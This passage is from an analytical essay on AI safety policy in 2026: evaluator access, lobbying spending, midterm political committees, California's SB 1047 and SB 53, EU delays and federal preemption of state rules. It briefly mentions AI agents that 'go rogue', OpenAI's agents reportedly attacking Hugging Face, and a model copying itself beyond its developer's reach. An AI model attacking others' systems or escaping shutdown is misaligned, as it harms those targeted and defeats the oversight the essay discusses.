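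In September Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they don't fulfill that promise, because they are short, restrict whom the evaluators can talk to, and don't require anyone to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired agree with him. They know the company well but may hold a grudge. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase.

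The companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since someone who steals a frontier model could use it without any safeguards. METR, which evaluates models, had two security incidents this year, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the details companies want to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Two of its sources said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking a right to approve whole reports.

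Companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture to assess it, even though the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it.

Two recent proposals would shift some of this control to governments. Kornbluh reports that a House bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. An expert report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommends that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers. If the auditors had to report their findings to the state, officials would no longer have to rely on companies to disclose problems voluntarily.

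### Do officials believe the companies?

Better information won't help much if officials don't take it seriously, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI say many don't. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, they write that policymakers they meet in Washington often think companies have their AI under control. An AI policy adviser they know told them in June 2025 that Congress generally didn't seem to believe AI companies' claims to be building superintelligence.

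They also accuse politicians and AI companies of each expecting the other to solve the problem. Politicians who talk about winning the race seem to assume that engineers will make the technology safe. Google's chief executive, they say, called the underlying risk of extinction "pretty high" but argued that people would be more likely to rally against it as it rose.

This would explain a lot, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from Yudkowsky and Soares's own meetings and one unnamed adviser, and it predates the incidents of 2026. Both men also campaign for much stricter limits on AI, so they may see officials who disagree with them as complacent.

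Other interviews and surveys don't settle the question. Nathan and Hyams did their interviews before ChatGPT existed, and the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security specialists rather than a sample of Congress. In the Times article, the legislators who wouldn't hurry had reasons, such as the election and Trump's opposition, that they could hold without doubting the companies. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who sits on an EU advisory board on AI, said "There are no adults in this room" and shares the suspicion that people wrongly assume someone responsible is in charge.

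At least a few legislators believe superintelligence is possible, since Sanders and Casar want to ban it. Trump's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes it harder to tell what other officials believe, because they can now use the term without thinking of a machine that surpasses people.

### Can governments buy the ability they lack?

A rich government that lacks experts could hire some, so a shortage may show that it doesn't care enough. Britain's experience supports this objection. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the AI Security Institute in 2023. Within three years it had recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and some of its staff chose it over jobs in San Francisco. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after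 Anthropic announced the model.

Britain also responded quickly to the summer's incidents. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The government will also spend £40 million on a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue (Professional Security's *Budget comments*).

The United States could easily afford to do the same. Obernolte thinks its centre needs about $100 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on training, research and internal computing in three days. His bill provides $20 million. He offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Transformer reports that House rules also prevented the committee from exceeding $20 million. Members of both parties supported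 more money, so some were willing but unable to provide it, though Congress could change its own rules.

The administration's actions are harder to excuse, because a lack of access to expert advice doesn't explain them. In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before officials restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

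Funding alone won't let governments keep up with AI. A new team needs time to learn, and a government can build expertise without using it to make binding rules, as Britain has with its AI institute.

Shortages of time and talent are a poor excuse for government testers' lack of access. EU officials already have the power to demand information from AI developers. Congress could give American testers a similar power and make the companies pay for the inspections.

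## Has industry lobbying weakened the rules?

Congress could give American testers the powers they lack, but the companies it would have to regulate can afford to fight this. Such companies often win because, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little.

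Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. The country would gain $3.4 billion at a cost of $1 billion. Each company would still have good reason to spend $20 million to stop the rule, while few citizens would spend even ten minutes supporting a $10 benefit. Legislators would therefore hear mostly from the companies.

AI companies also have influence because officials depend on them for much of what they know about frontier models, and because politicians want the jobs and tax revenue they bring. The companies can also hire people who know how Congress works. OpenAI's lobbyists include a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham, according to Legis1. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator ends up serving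 the industry it is supposed to control.

### How much do AI companies spend on lobbying?

Eleven of the largest technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but its figures come from the companies' official filings. Meta spent nearly $6 million between April and June, Alphabet $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, though all three also lobby on other subjects, such as privacy and trade.

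Companies that specialise in AI spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. In filings for July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog's higher total. The companies use different accounting methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

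These are small sums for such rich companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million would pay for about an hour and a half of the computing it uses for training, research and internal work. But lobbying is cheap compared with what it can affect. Six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June, roughly ten times the staff of the American centre that tests frontier models.

Lobbying filings list the bills a company discussed, but not whether it supported or opposed them. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists more than a dozen bills, on subjects from chip exports to children's safety. In 2025 the company reported lobbying on the AI provisions of Trump's budget bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Those provisions included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, but someone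 who saw only the filing might think Anthropic wanted it.

Some of the lobbying money goes towards seeking government support, such as help with data centres and electricity, rather than fighting safety rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying has been as much about winning such support as about deterring regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

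The totals also leave out some of the most valuable access, because a chief executive who can talk to the president directly doesn't need a large lobbying budget. Issue One points out that the White House has given advisory roles to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen. Lau and colleagues report that Huang lobbied for months before Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

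The side with more money doesn't reliably win, though. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000. They found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. On most issues, policy didn't change, which suited whoever was defending the existing rules.

In AI, companies that don't want a federal law on catastrophic risk have that advantage, because there isn't one yet. Supporters of a bill need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Opponents can block it at any one of these stages. They could succeed without changing many minds, and it would be hard to tell whether the bill would have failed without their lobbying.

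### What did the money do in the midterms?

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state ones, and Public First wants stricter oversight. Both promote AI and get much of their money from technology companies or investors. The table combines results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with donor information from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

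| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the first $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

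Anthropic's donations of about $40 million were roughly seven times its spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. They also contradict a claim in Infobae by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a pro-safety group, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The two networks don't account for all the political spending. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta set up its own committee, partly to oppose state regulation. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reported that Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm gave at least $115.5 million to political committees, but that $47.5 million of this went to a cryptocurrency group.

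Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had safe seats and would have won without it, so its 85% success rate is weak evidence that its support swayed elections. A donor may still benefit from backing a certain winner, because a grateful member of Congress might take the donor's calls.

The network's best-known victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Leading the Future's attacks seemed to help him at first. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described them as a nice boost for a candidate who was then far from the front of a crowded field.

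Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from it. In November, its Senate candidate in South Carolina, Darline Graham, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, despite more than $4 million from the network. Public First, meanwhile, helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major AI laws in their states.

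Some politicians don't do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Campaign money might have more influence on politicians who never become targets. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision wouldn't appear in any election result or spending report. But the same legislator might also have noticed how many candidates won by attacking technology companies, so it's hard to say whether the midterms made Congress more or less willing to regulate AI.

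### How did California's safety bill change?

California provides better evidence about the effects of lobbying, because the public can compare drafts. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee them.

Wiener weakened the bill that August. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the new division and gave its main duties to an existing agency. He limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and dropped a requirement for companies to say before training which tests they would run. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a common standard in lawsuits over accidents, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a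 model was safe.

AI companies had asked for some of this. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic objected to the division's detailed guidance and to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a company before any harm occurred. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's*, Wiener said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's "very reasonable amendments". This is direct evidence that a company's lobbying weakened a safety bill. Pre-harm enforcement matters more for extinction than for any other risk, because nobody could enforce the law afterwards.

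Not all of the amendments helped the companies. Calvin, whose organisation supported the bill, notes that they also required developers to publish their safety plans and let the state set binding rules for auditors. The amendments won Anthropic's cautious support, but Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. Before raising these objections, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

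A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models, so his first objection can't have been decisive. The second might have been, because SB 53 requires much less of companies. The table compares three versions of the rules.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, earlier drafts | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Companies had to disclose whether they had it | Not required |
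| Independent audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None |
| New liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $10 million | $1 million |

Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and their report could explain some of the differences, but not the removal of the audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the July 2025 draft included audits to carry out the experts' recommendation on outside assessments. An auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own safety rules, which is SB 53's main requirement.

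Nobody has publicly established who got the audits removed. Lawmakers agreed to let companies disclose less detail partly because the technology industry asked them to, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. The evidence that lobbying led to other late changes is circumstantial. When a reporter asked Wiener about changes to the bill's whistleblower protections, he couldn't recall key details, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

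New York also reduced its maximum fines. The state's bill allowed up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the RAISE Act that takes effect in January allows up to $3 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

Companies clearly influenced California's rules, but a version without their changes might never have become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Wiener had weakened it, so he would probably have vetoed the original too. A stronger law might not have worked as intended either. A company able to shut down a model might not know that it needed to, or might find out only after the model had copied itself elsewhere.

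### Did lobbying delay Europe's rules?

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay the main parts of the AI Act by two years. The request covered the duties on general-purpose models and the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on time that August. But in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and the EU has since put most of them off until December 2027 or August 2028. The companies seem to have got half of what they wanted.

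The Commission had another reason to delay only the rules for high-risk systems. The technical standards that companies needed for those systems weren't ready, while the Commission had just published the code of practice for general-purpose models. Lobbying may have made a delay easier to agree on, but the unfinished standards better explain why only the high-risk rules were late. Those rules mostly concern present harms, and the EU kept the rules meant to prevent a loss of control.

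Mistral had also lobbied against the duties on general-purpose models while the EU was still negotiating the Act. One of its advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In late 2023 the EU's three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy, proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules with penalties. Despite this support, Mistral failed to keep binding rules out of the final Act.

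### Will Congress override the states?

Many AI companies want "preemption", meaning a single national law that overrides state rules. A company that sells the same model everywhere can reasonably object to complying with 50 different laws. But a national law could also replace the only binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk with weaker ones, or with none.

The first big attempt to override state AI rules came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years and put no federal rules in its place. Large technology companies pushed for the provision, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech's lobbying*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

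Olson's theory would have predicted the opposite result, since the companies were organised and had a great deal at stake. But the same was true of their opponents. Forty state attorneys general objected, Republican governors didn't want to lose their powers, and children's safety campaigners and musicians had laws of their own to protect. Preventing extinction has few natural lobbyists because it benefits everyone a little, but in this case the people worried about extinction could rely on groups with other concerns.

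Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to limit state AI laws. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed state regulation. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) credits the investment firm with successfully pushing for the order. But Johnston is a critic of the firm, and Trump might have signed the order without its pressure, since he already wanted fewer rules. The order also can't replace state laws with a national framework, which requires an act of Congress.

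Supporters of overriding state AI laws now offer national safety rules in return. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Stan reports that the Senate draft combines an override of state laws with a power to block unsafe models. This trade could improve safety if Congress passed strong national rules, because a federal agency could do much more than California to stop a dangerous model.

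The main dispute is over whether national rules should be a floor, which would let states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. Lori Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast, Ted Lieu would reject a ceiling and is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a floor.

Eighteen months after the Senate vote, companies still haven't persuaded Congress to override the states, their clearest lobbying failure so far. But the dispute helps anyone who wants no federal law. Trahan and Jay Obernolte both want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they now disagree partly over how their bill would treat the states. Nobody can say whether Congress would have passed a safety law by now if companies had never asked for an override.

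### Do companies that ask for rules want them?

Some AI companies have asked for stricter rules, so industry lobbying hasn't always aimed to weaken them. Several developers backed SB 813, California's law on organisations that verify AI safety. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed it.

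Critics can point to the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often get the regulation they want and use it to keep competitors out. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The large company might support the law because it would burden the smaller competitor more.

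Investors in start-ups emphasize this danger. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policies the biggest threat to what they call "Little Tech". They also have an interest in the matter, because their firm invests in technology start-ups and manages more than $100 billion.

Lawmakers can make it harder for large companies to use safety rules against newcomers by exempting small companies. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. A company that wants to use the rules against newcomers has reason to oppose these exemptions, so its position on them is some evidence of its motives. However, a small company could build a dangerous model without being subject to the heaviest duties.

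A company's motives are harder to judge when it supports a rule it already follows. Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI into law and create "a level playing field" (Senator Scott Wiener's office). A company could want that to make everyone safer or to make its rivals bear the same costs.

A company's support for a rule means more when the rule would hurt that company. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it argued against enforcing SB 1047 before harm occurred, which was the part of the bill most likely to interfere with its work. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release, which could hurt Anthropic at least as much as its rivals.

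OpenAI's position also changed over time. It opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it proposed that the government give AI companies relief from regulation in return for their cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). It called for mandatory rules only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and several states had passed laws. It may have learned from the attack, or it may have decided that regulation was coming and that it preferred one national law to several state laws. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future make the second explanation seem more plausible, but he gave the money personally.

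Companies' responses to Trahan's bill could help distinguish these motives. A company that mainly wants to escape state laws will support national rules only if they bar states from passing stricter ones. A company that mainly wants safety should accept national rules that let states go further, or rules that bar stricter state laws but are strong enough that California would have little reason to add to them.
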